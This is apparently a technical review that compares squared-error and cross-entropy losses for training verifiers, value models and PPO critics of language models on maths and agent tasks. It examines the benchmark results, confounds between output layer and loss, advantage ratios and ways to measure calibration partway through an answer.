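- binary cross-entropy on the success rate, with a two-class softmax;
- cross-entropy over nine bins, one for each possible success rate from 0/8 to 8/8, with a Gaussian spread around the label.

All three outputs stay between 0 and 1, so an unbounded head can't explain the differences. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, averaged over three random seeds. Beam search here is guided decoding that keeps the highest-scoring unfinished answers after each step.

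| Base model and test | Squared error | Binary cross-entropy | Nine-bin cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH500, best of 128 | 30.6 | 31.4 | 31.6 |
| Qwen, GSM8K, best of 128 | 90.4 | 90.0 | 90.3 |
| Qwen, MATH500, beam search | 56.0 | 55.2 | 56.4 |
| Qwen, GSM8K, beam search | 88.2 | 88.6 | 88.1 |
| DeepSeek, MATH500, best of 128 | 24.4 | 25.8 | 25.0 |
| DeepSeek, GSM8K, best of 128 | 83.5 | 85.6 | 85.4 |
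| DeepSeek, MATH500, beam search | 42.6 | 46.8 | 46.4 |
| DeepSeek, GSM8K, beam search | 81.0 | 84.7 | 84.7 |

With DeepSeek, both forms of cross-entropy beat squared error in all four tests, while with Qwen the order of the losses changes from test to test. The researchers also tried best-of-N selection with 8, 16, 32 and 64 answers. Averaged over all five values of N, binary cross-entropy leads squared error with DeepSeek by 0.8 points on MATH500 and 1.6 on GSM8K. With Qwen, it leads by 0.2 points on MATH500 and trails by 0.1 on GSM8K. Cross-entropy with nine bins does no better overall than with two classes.

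The paper does not report how much results varied between seeds. It says that all results passed a significance test at the 5% level, but does not say which differences were tested. MATH500 has only 500 problems, so an accuracy near 25% has a standard error of about 1.9 points from the choice of problems alone. Some of this error cancels when comparing verifiers, because all of them were tested on the same problems. Still, binary cross-entropy's 1.4-point lead with DeepSeek in the best-of-128 test is a difference of seven problems.

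The largest differences, about four points in beam search with DeepSeek, are also the least certain. *Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Structural Prior Injection* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025), by the same team, reports a second comparison with the same generator and training procedure. Its best-of-N results for DeepSeek with squared error on MATH500 are identical to those in the variance-reduction paper at all five values of N, so they probably come from the same verifier. But it reports 46.2% accuracy for that verifier in beam search with a beam size of eight, while the variance-reduction paper reports 42.6%. Using the higher figure would shrink the lead for binary cross-entropy from 4.2 points to 0.6.

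Different search settings could explain this, although the Qwen verifier trained with squared error scores 56.0% in both papers. If the settings were the same, the scores from two runs of one method differed by almost as much as the scores from the two losses. The GSM8K result can't settle the question, because only the variance-reduction paper includes that test.

Sun and colleagues also used different output layers for the two losses. The squared-error verifiers pass the logit of a special token, added to the vocabulary, through a sigmoid, while the binary cross-entropy verifiers use a new linear layer with two outputs. All the verifiers used the same learning rate and made one pass over the data. Squared error through a sigmoid produces small gradients when the model is confidently wrong, so the squared-error verifiers might have needed a higher learning rate or longer training.

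The structural-prior paper helps to separate the loss from the output layer. It includes squared error on a single probability, squared error on the average of a nine-bin softmax, and cross-entropy on the same nine bins. The first two have the same loss with different output layers, and the last two have the same output layer with different losses. On MATH500, the percentages of problems solved were:

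| Base model and test | One probability, squared error | Nine bins, squared error | Nine bins, cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, best-of-N average | 28.4 | 28.7 | 29.0 |
| DeepSeek, best-of-N average | 23.0 | 24.4 | 24.6 |
| Qwen, beam search, size 8 | 56.0 | 56.4 | 56.0 |
| DeepSeek, beam search, size 8 | 46.2 | 46.0 | 47.0 |

For DeepSeek in best-of-N selection, changing the output layer added 1.4 points, and then changing the loss added only 0.2. Comparing only the first and last columns would make the whole gain look like an effect of cross-entropy. In beam search, neither change has a consistent effect. This paper doesn't report seeds or spread, and it doesn't test binary cross-entropy. It isn't an independent replication of the other paper, because the two share a team, a setup and apparently at least one verifier.

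In the nine-bin classification, Sun and colleagues gave each label a Gaussian spread with variance ȳ(1 − ȳ)/8, which matches the noise in a success rate from eight rollouts. The variance is zero when the label is 0 or 1, so smoothing doesn't pull those labels inward. This smoothing worked better than putting all the weight on one bin. With squared error, the number of bins and the values assigned to them also affected accuracy, even though several of these designs could represent the same ideal predictions.

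Adding labels for unfinished answers had a much larger effect. When Sun and colleagues trained the DeepSeek verifier with squared error on complete answers only, beam search solved 14.0% of problems, compared with 46.2% when the verifier also learned from unfinished answers. For Qwen, the figures were 45.8% and 56.0%. Reducing label noise with ComMCS had a smaller effect. It raised the DeepSeek nine-bin verifier's best-of-N average on MATH500 by 1.4 points, about as much as changing the output layer did. The Qwen verifier's average rose by 0.3 points.

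### When the scores have to be probabilities

Best-of-N selection and beam search compare answers to the same problem, so only the order of the scores matters, and scores outside 0 to 1 do no harm. Cross-entropy can help only by ranking the answers more accurately, not by giving more accurate probabilities. This may be why the losses differ so little in these tests.

An error that depends on something besides the true value can change how answers are ranked. For example, a verifier that overrates long answers may score a long answer with a true value of 0.4 higher than a short one with a true value of 0.5. Recalibrating the scores with a single increasing function can't correct this, because it keeps them in the same order.

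Weighted voting adds up the scores of the solutions that give each answer, so the size of the scores matters. If three solutions with values of 0.3 agree on one answer and a single solution with a value of 0.8 gives another, the first answer wins by 0.9 to 0.8. If the verifier outputs the squares of these values instead, the second answer wins by 0.64 to 0.27. A linear head can also output a negative score, in which case an extra solution lowers the total for its own answer.

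Wang and colleagues ran into this problem with their Bradley–Terry model. Passing its scores through a sigmoid made no difference to best-of-N selection, but weighted voting needed it to keep improving with more samples. But true probabilities aren't necessarily the best voting weights, because solutions from one model often share the same mistake. Better calibration could therefore leave the vote's accuracy unchanged or even reduce it.

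Probabilities matter most when an engineer has to divide a fixed number of attempts between problems. This assumes that a program can check the attempts, as with code and its tests, so that one success is enough. If each attempt on a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

For a true success rate of 0.02 and 50 attempts, this is 64%. If the value model predicts 0.05 instead, the engineer expects 92%.

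To solve as many problems as possible, the engineer should give each new attempt to the problem where it adds the most. After b failures in b attempts are allowed for in the plan, attempt number b + 1 adds

p × (1 − p)^b

to the chance of success. Consider ten attempts and two problems, with true success rates of 0.10 and 0.02. The tenth attempt on the easier problem still adds about 0.039, more than the first attempt on the harder one, so the easier problem should get all ten. The chance of solving it is then 65%. If the value model predicts 0.05 for the harder problem, the rule gives that problem two attempts and the easier one eight. The expected number of solved problems falls from 0.65 to 0.61, even though the model ranked the two problems correctly.

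The same mistake can matter less when the engineer has more attempts to allocate. With 60 attempts, the best split under the true rates is 23 on the easier problem and 37 on the harder one, while the wrong prediction leads the engineer to choose 24 and 36. The expected number of solved problems hardly changes, because both plans give the easier problem enough attempts to make success likely. The engineer would still be far too optimistic about the harder problem.

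Cross-entropy penalizes errors on probabilities near 0 more heavily than squared error does, so a network that can't fit every prefix should predict low success rates more accurately if trained with cross-entropy. Neither paper by Sun and colleagues tests this, because best-of-N selection and beam search compare scores only within a problem.

Even a calibrated prediction can be too optimistic here. Suppose the value model can't distinguish two equally common kinds of problem, one with a success rate of 0.04 and one that the language model never solves. Both losses train it to predict 0.02 for each, which matches the observed frequency. The formula then gives a 64% chance of success in 50 attempts, but the real chance is only 44%, the average of 87% for the first kind and zero for the second. The engineer needs a value model that can tell the two kinds apart, or a plan that lowers the estimate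 for a problem after each failed attempt.

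## Which loss works better for a critic during reinforcement learning?

Cross-entropy performed modestly better than squared error in recent experiments with language-model critics, but most of those experiments changed the critic's output layer along with its loss. Bounding the output can stabilize training even when the loss stays the same, so part of the improvement may come from the bound.

### How a critic's error reaches the policy

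If the critic predicts q for a prefix and the rollout ends in outcome y, the next token gets the advantage y − q. The update makes tokens with positive advantages more likely and tokens with negative advantages less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

Suppose the true value is 0.4 but the critic predicts 0.6. A success then earns +0.4 instead of +0.6, and a failure earns −0.6 instead of −0.4. Every advantage at that prefix is 0.2 too low, whichever token the model chose. A shared shift like this cancels out on average, because the probabilities of the possible next tokens add up to 1 and an update can't lower all of them. The error doesn't change the average direction of the update, but it makes individual updates noisier. At a prefix with true value p, the mean squared advantage is

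p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

In the example, the critic's error raises the mean squared difference between outcome and prediction from 0.24 to 0.28. If p is 0.01 and the critic predicts 0.21, an error of the same size raises it from about 0.01 to 0.05. Errors therefore add the most noise, relative to the unavoidable noise, when success is very rare or almost certain.

The cancellation relies on the real outcome. Many programs use a more general formula, generalized advantage estimation, which adds up the later changes in the critic's predictions and gives distant ones less weight. If q₁, q₂, q₃ and so on are the predictions from the current prefix onward, the advantage is

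(q₂ − q₁) + λ(q₃ − q₂) + λ²(q₄ − q₃) + …,

with the outcome y in place of the prediction after the last token. At λ = 1 the intermediate predictions cancel and leave y − q₁. At λ = 0 only the first change remains. If the critic then overrates one continuation by 0.2, the model gets an undeserved bonus of 0.2 each time it chooses that continuation, and more rollouts don't average the bonus away.

### Earlier results from games and robotics

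Much of the current interest in classification for critics goes back to *Stop Regressing*, in which researchers at Google DeepMind replaced squared error with cross-entropy over many bins. They compared several ways of turning a numerical target into a label. A two-hot label splits its weight between the two nearest bins so that their average equals the target exactly. HL-Gauss centers a bell curve of width σ on the target y and gives a bin with edges a and b the weight

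Φ((b − y)/σ) − Φ((a − y)/σ),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

On 60 Atari games, HL-Gauss beat both squared error and C51, an older method that predicts the whole distribution of future rewards. Two-hot labels did worse than squared error. HL-Gauss improved scores by about 30% in larger game-playing networks and raised peak performance in simulated robotic grasping by 67%. A 125-million-parameter transformer that played the word game Wordle improved by about 40%. The paper also reports a gain in chess, but the baseline there was labels that put all their weight on one bin, not squared error.

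Two of the controls matter for language models. Squared error did no better with the same softmax output as HL-Gauss, so in these games the bounded output alone doesn't explain HL-Gauss's gain. The two losses performed about equally when the researchers made the games deterministic by removing the usual 25% chance of repeating the player's previous action.

The Atari critics predicted sums of rewards that could take many values, and their targets came partly from their own later predictions. Here the verifier returns 0 or 1, and when every target is 0 or 1, most of the bins never contain a target.

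### Five critics for one language model

*Start Classifying* (August 2026) applied HL-Gauss to language models that learn from a verifier. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that uses a critic. They set λ to 1, sampled 16 answers per problem and trained only the critic for the first 30 steps. The PPO runs differed only in the critic's output layer and loss.

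The Bernoulli critic has two classes and uses binary cross-entropy. The other classification critics have 101 bins. A one-hot label puts all its weight on the bin that contains the outcome. The test covered five sets of competition problems, with 256 attempts per problem:

| Critic | Average accuracy (%) | Problems solved at least once in 256 attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error, linear head | 15.88 | 38.48 |
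| Bernoulli | 15.50 | 45.67 |
| One-hot, 101 bins | 14.86 | 43.55 |
| Two-hot, 101 bins | 17.55 | 45.00 |
| HL-Gauss, 101 bins | 18.74 | 48.06 |
| No critic (DAPO) | 16.00 | 42.34 |
| Model before reinforcement learning | 4.62 | 40.74 |

Binary cross-entropy and squared error were nearly tied on average accuracy, but the policy trained with the cross-entropy critic solved more problems at least once. These results can differ because the number of problems solved at least once is very sensitive to rare successes. If training raises the chance of solving a hard problem from 0.1% to 0.4%, average accuracy on it rises by only 0.3 points, while the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts rises from 23% to 64%. The policy trained with the squared-error critic was more than three times as accurate on average as the original model, but it solved fewer problems at least once.

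The percentages correspond to 220 problems, 100 in one set and 30 in each of the others. The Bernoulli critic's policy solved 15 more of them than the squared-error critic's, and the HL-Gauss critic's solved another five. A problem with a true success rate of 1 in 256 has a 63% chance of counting as solved, so some of these differences could change if the researchers sampled the answers again.

HL-Gauss also beat squared error in three other settings. With Qwen3-4B-Base, it raised average accuracy from 15.33% to 17.18% and the share of problems solved at least once from 53.40% to 57.13%, with gains on all five sets. It raised accuracy from 37.45% to 39.15% on maths with a code interpreter, and from 44.91% to 47.13% on questions that require a search engine. These runs support HL-Gauss over squared error with a linear head, but they didn't include a Bernoulli critic and don't separate the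 effects of cross-entropy, bounded predictions and smoothing.

### Why the many-bin critics should agree

At λ = 1, every target in the main experiment is 0 or 1, so HL-Gauss uses only two non-overlapping labels, a bell curve around 0 for every failure and another around 1 for every success. The bins run from −0.1 to 1.1, which is wide enough to avoid the bias that comes from cutting the curves off.

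Let m be the total probability that the critic gives to the bins around 1. If the critic has learned the shape of the two curves, its loss is binary cross-entropy up to additive constants, with −ln m for a success and −ln(1 − m) for a failure. The same holds for one-hot and two-hot labels, so the ideal prediction for all these critics is the true value, apart from tiny rounding errors.

The researchers suggest that a critic with many outputs might learn better because its gradient can reach the hidden state h along many directions. But once the critic has learned the two shapes, that advantage is gone. Write w̄₁ for the average of the weight vectors of the success bins, weighted by the success label, and w̄₀ for the same average over the failure bins. The gradient at h is then

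(m − y) × (w̄₁ − w̄₀),

which always lies along one direction, as it does for a single logit. The extra directions can matter only early in training, or where the critic hasn't yet matched the shapes.

Smoothing could still change how fast the critic learns. Under plain gradient descent on the outputs, the log-odds of success move about a third as fast with HL-Gauss labels as with one-hot labels, because each update spreads over several bins. The researchers used AdamW, which rescales the steps for each weight and would offset much of this difference. Trying several learning rates for the Bernoulli critic would show whether speed explains the gap.

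The one-hot critic is almost the same model as the Bernoulli critic once its 99 unused bins have probabilities near zero. Yet their policies scored 27.8% and 34.1% on AIME 2024, a gap of 6.3 points. HL-Gauss beat squared error by only 0.9 points on those problems, and by at most 5.2 points on any set. The paper reports no error bars or repeated runs with different random seeds, so it doesn't directly show how much scores vary between otherwise identical runs.

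The results for different amounts of smoothing are also hard to explain by what the labels mean:

| Width of the bell curve | Average accuracy (%) | Solved at least once (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No smoothing (one-hot) | 14.86 | 43.55 |
| 0.75 bins | 18.74 | 48.06 |
| 1 bin | 17.00 | 45.99 |
| 2 bins | 16.48 | 44.49 |

The researchers attribute the decline at greater widths to fine differences in value being blurred. But when outcomes are only 0 or 1, the labels contain no fine differences to blur, and the two curves stay well apart at all three widths. The main result uses the width that did best on the same test sets, so it might be slightly too favorable, although *Stop Regressing* had already recommended a width of 0.75.

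There is still a pattern in favor of spreading the labels. The two-hot run and all three HL-Gauss runs reached higher average accuracy than the squared-error, Bernoulli and one-hot runs. If repeated runs confirm this, the cause must be how the critics train, since their ideal predictions are the same. The pattern is weaker on problems solved at least once, where the Bernoulli critic beat the two-hot critic and the HL-Gauss critic with the widest smoothing.

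### The ratio of failure to success advantages

*Start Classifying* explains the gain from HL-Gauss partly by the balance between rewards and penalties. On AIME 2024 at the end of training, the average advantages were:

| Critic | After a success | After a failure | Ratio of sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | +0.227 | −0.597 | 2.63 |
| HL-Gauss | +0.458 | −0.466 | 1.02 |

The researchers treat a ratio near 1 as a sign of good calibration. But the right ratio depends on how often the rollouts succeed. Let r be the share of predictions that come from successful rollouts. If the critic is right on average, its mean prediction is r and the mean advantage is zero, so

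r × (average success advantage) = (1 − r) × (average size of failure advantage).

Dividing gives a ratio of r/(1 − r), the odds of success. If 80% of rollouts succeed, a critic that is right on average produces a ratio of 4. A ratio of 1 is correct only if half of the rollouts succeed.

A ratio of 2.63 would be correct if the success rate were 72%, and a ratio of 1.02 if it were about 50%. The sample excluded problems on which every rollout succeeded or every rollout failed, and the paper doesn't give the success rate on the rest, but the main results allow a rough estimate. The squared-error critic's policy succeeded on 34.3% of its AIME 2024 attempts and solved 63.3% of the problems at least once, so its average success rate on those problems was about 54%. Excluding problems that it always solved would lower this figure. The corresponding rate for HL-Gauss is about 46%.

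If each critic scored its own policy's rollouts, the squared-error critic's predictions were about 0.15 too high on average, and HL-Gauss's were about 0.04 too high. The squared-error critic probably did overestimate success on these problems, but the ratio alone isn't enough to show it.

Earlier in training, the critic with the ratio nearer to 1 may have been the worse one. At step 30 the ratios were 0.134 for squared error and 0.337 for HL-Gauss, which would be correct if the policy's success rate were 12% and 25%, respectively. If step 30 marks the end of the critic's warm-up, the policy was still the original model, which solved 10.7% of its AIME 2024 attempts, or about 15% on the problems it could solve at all. Both rates are closer to squared error's 12% than to HL-Gauss's 25%.

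The imbalance might not affect the policy, because many PPO programs normalize advantages by subtracting the batch average and dividing by the standard deviation. Subtracting the average makes the new batch average zero, and by the identity above, the ratio then equals the odds of success for any critic. With equal numbers of successes and failures, this turns squared error's +0.227 and −0.597 into +0.412 and −0.412. The researchers write that the asymmetry remains after normalization because normalization only shifts and rescales the numbers, but the shift changes the ratio. The error that does remain is the part that differs from one prefix to another.

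### Testing the predictions against 256 continuations

*Start Classifying* also compares predictions with observed success rates, which is a more direct test. The researchers took four prefixes from each of a set of AIME 2024 rollouts, 7,680 in total, and estimated each prefix's true value from 256 continuations. HL-Gauss had a Brier score 19.4% lower than squared error and an ECE 18.4% lower, and its largest gap between predicted and observed success rates in any bin was 27.9% smaller. The difference was greatest for prefixes with true values between 0 and 0.5, where the Brier score was 0.296 for squared error and 0.121 for HL-Gauss.

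The test didn't include the Bernoulli critic, so binary cross-entropy might have improved calibration just as much. The paper also doesn't specify which policy generated the continuations. Each critic had trained alongside its own policy, so if one policy generated them all, at least one critic was tested on the success rates of a policy it hadn't trained with.

The squared-error critic also overestimated prefixes with low true values and underestimated those with high ones, while the HL-Gauss critic's predictions stayed close to the true values throughout. This is good evidence that HL-Gauss was better at telling high-value prefixes from low-value ones, but weaker evidence that it was better calibrated. A critic that predicts the overall success rate for every prefix makes the same pattern of errors, yet is perfectly calibrated.

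### Bounding the output without changing the loss

*Best Practice Critic Optimization*, also from August 2026, tests the output range separately from the loss. The researchers fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on 1,460 maths problems that it could already solve. A sound training method should reach nearly 100% on such a small set, so a lower score points to a problem with the optimization. They changed one component at a time and trained for up to 1,500 iterations of 1,024 rollouts each.

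With a linear head and λ = 0.99, the critic predicted values far outside the range from 0 to 1, and training was unstable. The researchers then passed the output z through an arctangent:

q = ½ + arctan(z)/π.

The extreme predictions disappeared, and the average reward approached 1. The loss was squared error both before and after this change.

The bound also helped on a larger set of about 40,300 problems. When the researchers removed it from their full method, the reward rose more slowly and accuracy on AIME 2025 was lower. The full method also outperformed a critic with a linear head in two mixture-of-experts models with 30 billion parameters, but in that comparison they both added the bound and removed advantage normalization.

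The squared-error critic in *Start Classifying* could predict values outside the range 0 to 1, so part of the Bernoulli critic's lead on problems solved at least once might come from its bounded output. The size of this effect probably depends on λ. In the small-set experiment, impossible predictions affected both the advantages and the critic's own targets. *Start Classifying* uses λ = 1, where the targets are always real outcomes, so a prediction of 1.2 distorts the advantages at one prefix but doesn't affect other prefixes.

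The arctangent's success is a little surprising, because it weakens squared error's response to confident mistakes even more than a sigmoid does. If an answer succeeds after a prediction of 0.01, the gradient with respect to the network's output z is about −0.0006, compared with −0.02 for a sigmoid. But to predict 0.01, the network must output about −32 with an arctangent and only −4.6 with a sigmoid. A critic with an arctangent may therefore rarely become confident enough for the weak gradient to be a problem.

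### Changing only the loss

*TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) includes a comparison that changes only the loss and keeps the critic's output the same. The critic estimates a prefix's value by outputting a number at every token, adding up the numbers so far and passing the total through a sigmoid.

The design follows from Bayes' rule. If a token takes the answer from one prefix to the next, then

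log-odds of success after the token = log-odds before it + ln[P(token | success) / P(token | failure)].

The two probabilities are how often the model writes that token at that point in rollouts that go on to succeed and in those that go on to fail. In the tree from the beginning, the model takes step A in 87.5% of successful rollouts and 25% of failed ones. The ratio is 3.5 and its logarithm is 1.25. Adding this to the log-odds raises them from −0.41 to 0.85, which corresponds to raising the value from 0.4 to 0.7.

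This cumulative critic produced the most accurate policy when trained with cross-entropy, but with squared error, training deteriorated early and the final policy was much less accurate than all the others. Both versions of the critic have the same structure and the same bounded sigmoid output, so neither feature can explain the gap.

However, the cumulative design is an unusually hard test for squared error. If the critic's outputs average 0.01 over 1,000 tokens, they add up to a logit of 10, which gives a prediction of 0.99995. If that answer fails, the gradient with respect to the logit is about 1 with cross-entropy but only 0.00009 with squared error. A critic that computes each logit separately is less likely to drift into the flat part of the sigmoid, so the result may exaggerate the difference between the two losses for ordinary critics.

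Wang and colleagues also trained an ordinary critic with each loss. Cross-entropy led to higher accuracy than squared error during training, though the gap was smaller than between the two cumulative critics. The output layer probably changed along with the loss in this pair, since they describe adding a sigmoid only for cross-entropy.

They then held the policy fixed and tested whether the critics could tell if an answer was getting better or worse. They measured the true value at nine points in each answer, using 128 continuations per point, and compared the direction of each change with the critic's prediction:

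| Critic | Direction correct, all changes | Direction correct, clearer changes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, squared error | 50.5% | 51.2% |
| Ordinary, cross-entropy | 50.7% | 51.1% |
| Cumulative, cross-entropy | 52.7% | 53.9% |

Guessing would score 50%. On all changes, the 95% confidence intervals for the two ordinary critics run from about 49% to 52% and overlap almost completely. Changing the loss made no measurable difference on this test, and even the cumulative critic did only slightly better than chance. Some of the measured changes are noise, which limits how well any critic could score. The policy gain from cross-entropy in an ordinary critic must therefore come from something this test doesn't measure, such as more accurate overall levels or more stable training, or be due to chance.

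The paper's largest headline gains come from comparing a cumulative critic with an ordinary critic trained with squared error, so they don't isolate the effect of the loss. With the cumulative critic, average accuracy on the maths tests rose from 37.5% to 45.9% for Qwen3-8B-Base and from 34.6% to 41.6% for the four-billion-parameter model.

### One critic with both losses

A critic can use both losses when a task has rewards other than final success. In *From Outcomes to Steps*, Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026) trained agents that act over many steps in simulated apps and websites. Their critic has one head that predicts total reward with squared error and another that predicts the probability of success with binary cross-entropy. The policy's advantage combines the two, with more weight on the success head when its recent predictions have been accurate.

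They measured average success over four attempts on BFCL-v4, a test of calling software functions, and AppWorld, a test of completing tasks in apps:

| Critic | BFCL-v4 (%) | AppWorld (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Both heads | 51.75 | 49.12 |
| Both heads, but success predictions not used in the advantage | 46.25 | 43.97 |
| No success head | 43.25 | 39.91 |
| No reward head | 29.75 | 20.18 |
| Ordinary PPO | 36.25 | 26.68 |

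The second and third rows suggest that learning to predict success helps the rest of the critic, since adding the success head raised scores by three to four points even when the advantage ignored it. This benefit comes from the extra training task, so a second head trained with squared error might provide it too. The low scores without a reward head aren't evidence against cross-entropy, because the method shrinks the success-based advantage whenever the success head is unreliable, and without the reward head, nothing makes up for the smaller updates.

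According to the method's description, a critic without the success head should be an ordinary PPO critic, yet it scored 7 points higher than PPO on one test and 13 points higher on the other. Either the runs differ in something besides the heads, or their scores vary a lot by chance. In both cases, the smaller gaps in the table are hard to interpret.

### Targets made from the critic's own predictions

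A critic's targets can matter more than its loss. If the program computes them with λ below 1, each target mixes the final outcome with the critic's predictions at later tokens, and the outcome's weight is roughly λ to the power of the number of tokens left. At λ = 0.99, that weight is about 37% when 100 tokens remain but only 0.004% when 1,000 remain, so early in a long answer the critic learns almost entirely from its own later predictions.

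*Best Practice Critic Optimization* found that this can make a poor critic look excellent. The researchers tracked explained variance,

1 − variance(target − prediction) / variance(target),

which is 1 for a perfect fit. With bootstrapped targets at λ = 0.99, it quickly rose to nearly 1 while the policy's training remained unstable. The critic had learned to match targets that consisted largely of its earlier predictions. When the researchers trained it on final outcomes instead, explained variance fell to a more realistic level, and the policy's reward became steadier and rose faster. They kept λ = 0.99 for the policy's advantages, so the improvement came from the critic's targets alone.

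Cross-entropy doesn't protect the critic from wrong targets, because both losses are lowest when the prediction equals the average target, whether or not that average is correct. Bootstrapping does create practical differences between the designs, though. A linear head can produce a target of 1.2, for which binary cross-entropy has no minimum. A bounded head avoids this because a weighted average of numbers between 0 and 1 stays in that range. Bootstrapped targets can also fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so HL-Gauss no longer reduces to binary cross-entropy with two fixed labels. *Stop Regressing* used HL-Gauss successfully with bootstrapped targets, which might partly explain its large gains.

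Bootstrapping can work if the engineer checks the critic's error first. *Trust the Critic More* (Wen et al., September 2026) uses bootstrapped values for a problem only after the policy has solved it at least once and the critic's recent error, both overall and on that problem, has fallen below set limits. From then on, the language model usually writes only 10,000 more tokens from a prefix, and the critic scores the result. A quarter of these problems still get complete rollouts so that the critic's error can be measured.

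The method reached a peak score of 20.57% on olympiad-level proofs, compared with 18.50% for GRPO, which has no critic and compares complete answers to the same problem. It passed GRPO's peak with 2.5 times less computation for generating text. Removing the check on individual problems from a simpler variant lowered its score at step 40 from 15.33% to 13.10%.

The critic is the language model itself. It reads the problem and the partial answer, then writes a value from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Its training target is the average score of 16 continuations, rounded to the nearest 0.1, and the loss is the usual cross-entropy for predicting the next token. The paper doesn't compare this with any other loss.

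This form of cross-entropy has a different ideal prediction from the binary kind because the program takes the value the model considers most likely instead of averaging all 11 values. With single 0-or-1 outcomes as labels, the most likely label would be 1 for a prefix with a true value of 0.7 and 0 for one with a true value of 0.4. Averaging 16 continuations to produce each label avoids most of this problem. But with a 0-or-1 verifier and a true value of 0.03, all 16 continuations fail 61% of the time, so the critic's ideal prediction is 0 instead of 0.03. The proofs in this experiment earned partial credit, which makes such cases less clear-cut. Averaging the 11 values, weighted by their probabilities, would remove the distortion.

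The critic was still inaccurate on single prefixes. At step 80, its predictions differed from the average final score by 0.211 on average. The researchers had the model continue each prefix in 16 different ways, for up to 10,000 tokens each, and averaged the resulting values, some of which were the real scores of finished proofs. This reduced the error to 0.065. Showing the critic a correct solution also reduced its error at all four checkpoints tested. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* likewise found that, with the same loss, a critic given the reference answer explained more of the variance in outcomes.

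### Other recent critics

Squared error remains common in new work. *EasyPPO* (2026) focuses on stabilizing the critic but still trains it on final rewards with squared error. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) fits two critics to the same fixed value function, one that generates its estimate as text and one that uses a value head. The text-generating critic was more accurate in the long run. The paper repeats each setup with ten random seeds, which takes much less compute when no policy is being trained at the same time. The same design would suit a comparison of losses.

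*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) compares critics trained with the two losses, but the critics also had different targets. Those trained with binary cross-entropy predicted the value of each prefix, and the researchers subtracted neighboring predictions to find the steps that changed the chance of success. Others were trained with a weighted squared error to predict those changes directly. The direct predictions did about as well on one measure of a step's importance but almost completely failed on the measure based on correct answers. Changes between neighboring steps are usually small and noisy, so the failure may have little to do with squared error. Adding a loss that rewarded the correct order of prefixes made no difference to the cross-entropy critics.

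*Beyond Scalar Critics* goes further than HL-Gauss by modeling the whole distribution of returns, arguing that a single number hides rare but informative outcomes. This could help when rewards vary in size. But if a verifier returns only 0 or 1, the probability of success determines the whole distribution, so a perfect distributional critic would give the policy no more information than a perfect critic that predicts only that probability.

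## Which loss gives calibrated probabilities partway through an answer?

Either loss can give calibrated probabilities partway through an answer, but neither guarantees them. When both use a sigmoid, cross-entropy has a modest theoretical advantage over squared error because it ensures that the model's average prediction matches the success rate in the training data. There is little experimental evidence on this comparison. *Start Classifying* found better calibration for its HL-Gauss critic than for one trained with squared error, but the other studies described below each measured models trained in only one way.

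### Measuring the error at a prefix

To test a value model, an engineer has the language model answer prompts that the value model wasn't trained on, then cuts each answer at several positions. The same language model generates N new continuations from each cut, with the same sampling settings. The engineer compares the fraction that succeed, which estimates the true value p, with the value model's prediction q.

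The estimate from N continuations has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/N). With 256 continuations this is at most 0.031, so a gap of 0.03 at a single prefix may be noise. With 16 continuations the standard error can reach 0.125, and with 8 it can reach 0.18.

The same noise raises the Brier score, even for a perfect model. If the engineer compares predictions with success rates, a perfect model scores p(1 − p)/N on average, which is at most 0.001 for 256 continuations and 0.031 for 8. If the engineer compares them with single outcomes, its average score can be as high as 0.25. For success rates, subtracting r(1 − r)/(N − 1) at each prefix, where r is the observed success rate, removes the effect of the noise on average and leaves the mean of (q − p)².

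That remainder still combines miscalibration with failure to distinguish prefixes that have different true values. In the tree from the beginning, a model that predicts 0.4 at both A and B is calibrated, since 40% of those prefixes succeed, but its mean squared distance from the true values is 0.09. Measuring that distance precisely takes many continuations per prefix. Calibration alone can be measured more precisely by spreading the same number of continuations over more prefixes. Suppose the true values in one bin average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2. With 2,560 continuations, testing ten prefixes 256 times each gives the bin's success rate a standard error of 0.064, while testing 2,560 unrelated prefixes once each gives 0.010. Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026) prove in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* that the same rule applies to the gradients that update a policy, whose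 variance for a fixed number of rollouts is lowest with one rollout per prompt.

Noise also inflates the ECE, because the gap in each bin counts as positive whether the predictions are too high or too low. If a calibrated model predicts 0.5 for 100 independent outcomes, the observed success rate will differ from 0.5 by about 0.04 on average. *V-ECE* (2026), which compares ways of estimating calibration error, found all of them least accurate when the true error is small. An ECE of 0.02 from a few hundred outcomes therefore doesn't show that a model is miscalibrated.

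### Errors that cancel across positions

Suppose a value model predicts 0.6 for 1,000 early prefixes, of which 50% succeed, and 0.6 for 1,000 late prefixes, of which 70% succeed. Across all 2,000 prefixes, 60% succeed, so the ECE is zero. But the model's predictions are 0.1 too high for early prefixes and 0.1 too low for late ones, which could lead an engineer to continue weak answers early on and abandon good ones near the end. Measuring calibration separately for each range of positions reveals both errors.

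Wang and colleagues tested their cumulative critic TPPO by cutting answers at fixed fractions of their length. This is safe with the fresh continuations they used, but not with the original outcomes, because the final length can correlate with the result. Suppose every success ends at token 200, every failure ends at token 400, and nothing distinguishes them before token 200. A success is halfway through at token 100, where the true value is 0.5. Only successes have their halfway point there, so the original outcomes at that point are all 1, and a model that correctly predicted 0.5 would look far too pessimistic.

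### The drift test

Some errors are detectable without sampling new continuations. The average true value stays constant as the model writes, and the average calibrated prediction should too, because at every position it equals the share of answers that succeed.

To run the test, an engineer averages the predictions on held-out rollouts at token 0, token 100, token 200 and so on. Finished answers must stay in the average, with their outcome of 0 or 1 in place of a prediction. Suppose half the answers end by token 100 and 80% of those succeed, while 40% of the longer ones succeed. The average true value starts at 0.6 and stays there when finished answers are included. Among only the answers still running after token 100, it is 0.4, so leaving out the finished ones would make the average appear to fall.

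Fixed fractions of the final length don't work for checking calibration, because even perfect predictions can look miscalibrated. In the example with successes of 200 tokens and failures of 400, the average true value is 0.5 at the start but 0.25 at the halfway points, although half the answers succeed. Absolute token positions avoid this problem, as do rules that depend only on the text so far, such as the end of the third paragraph.

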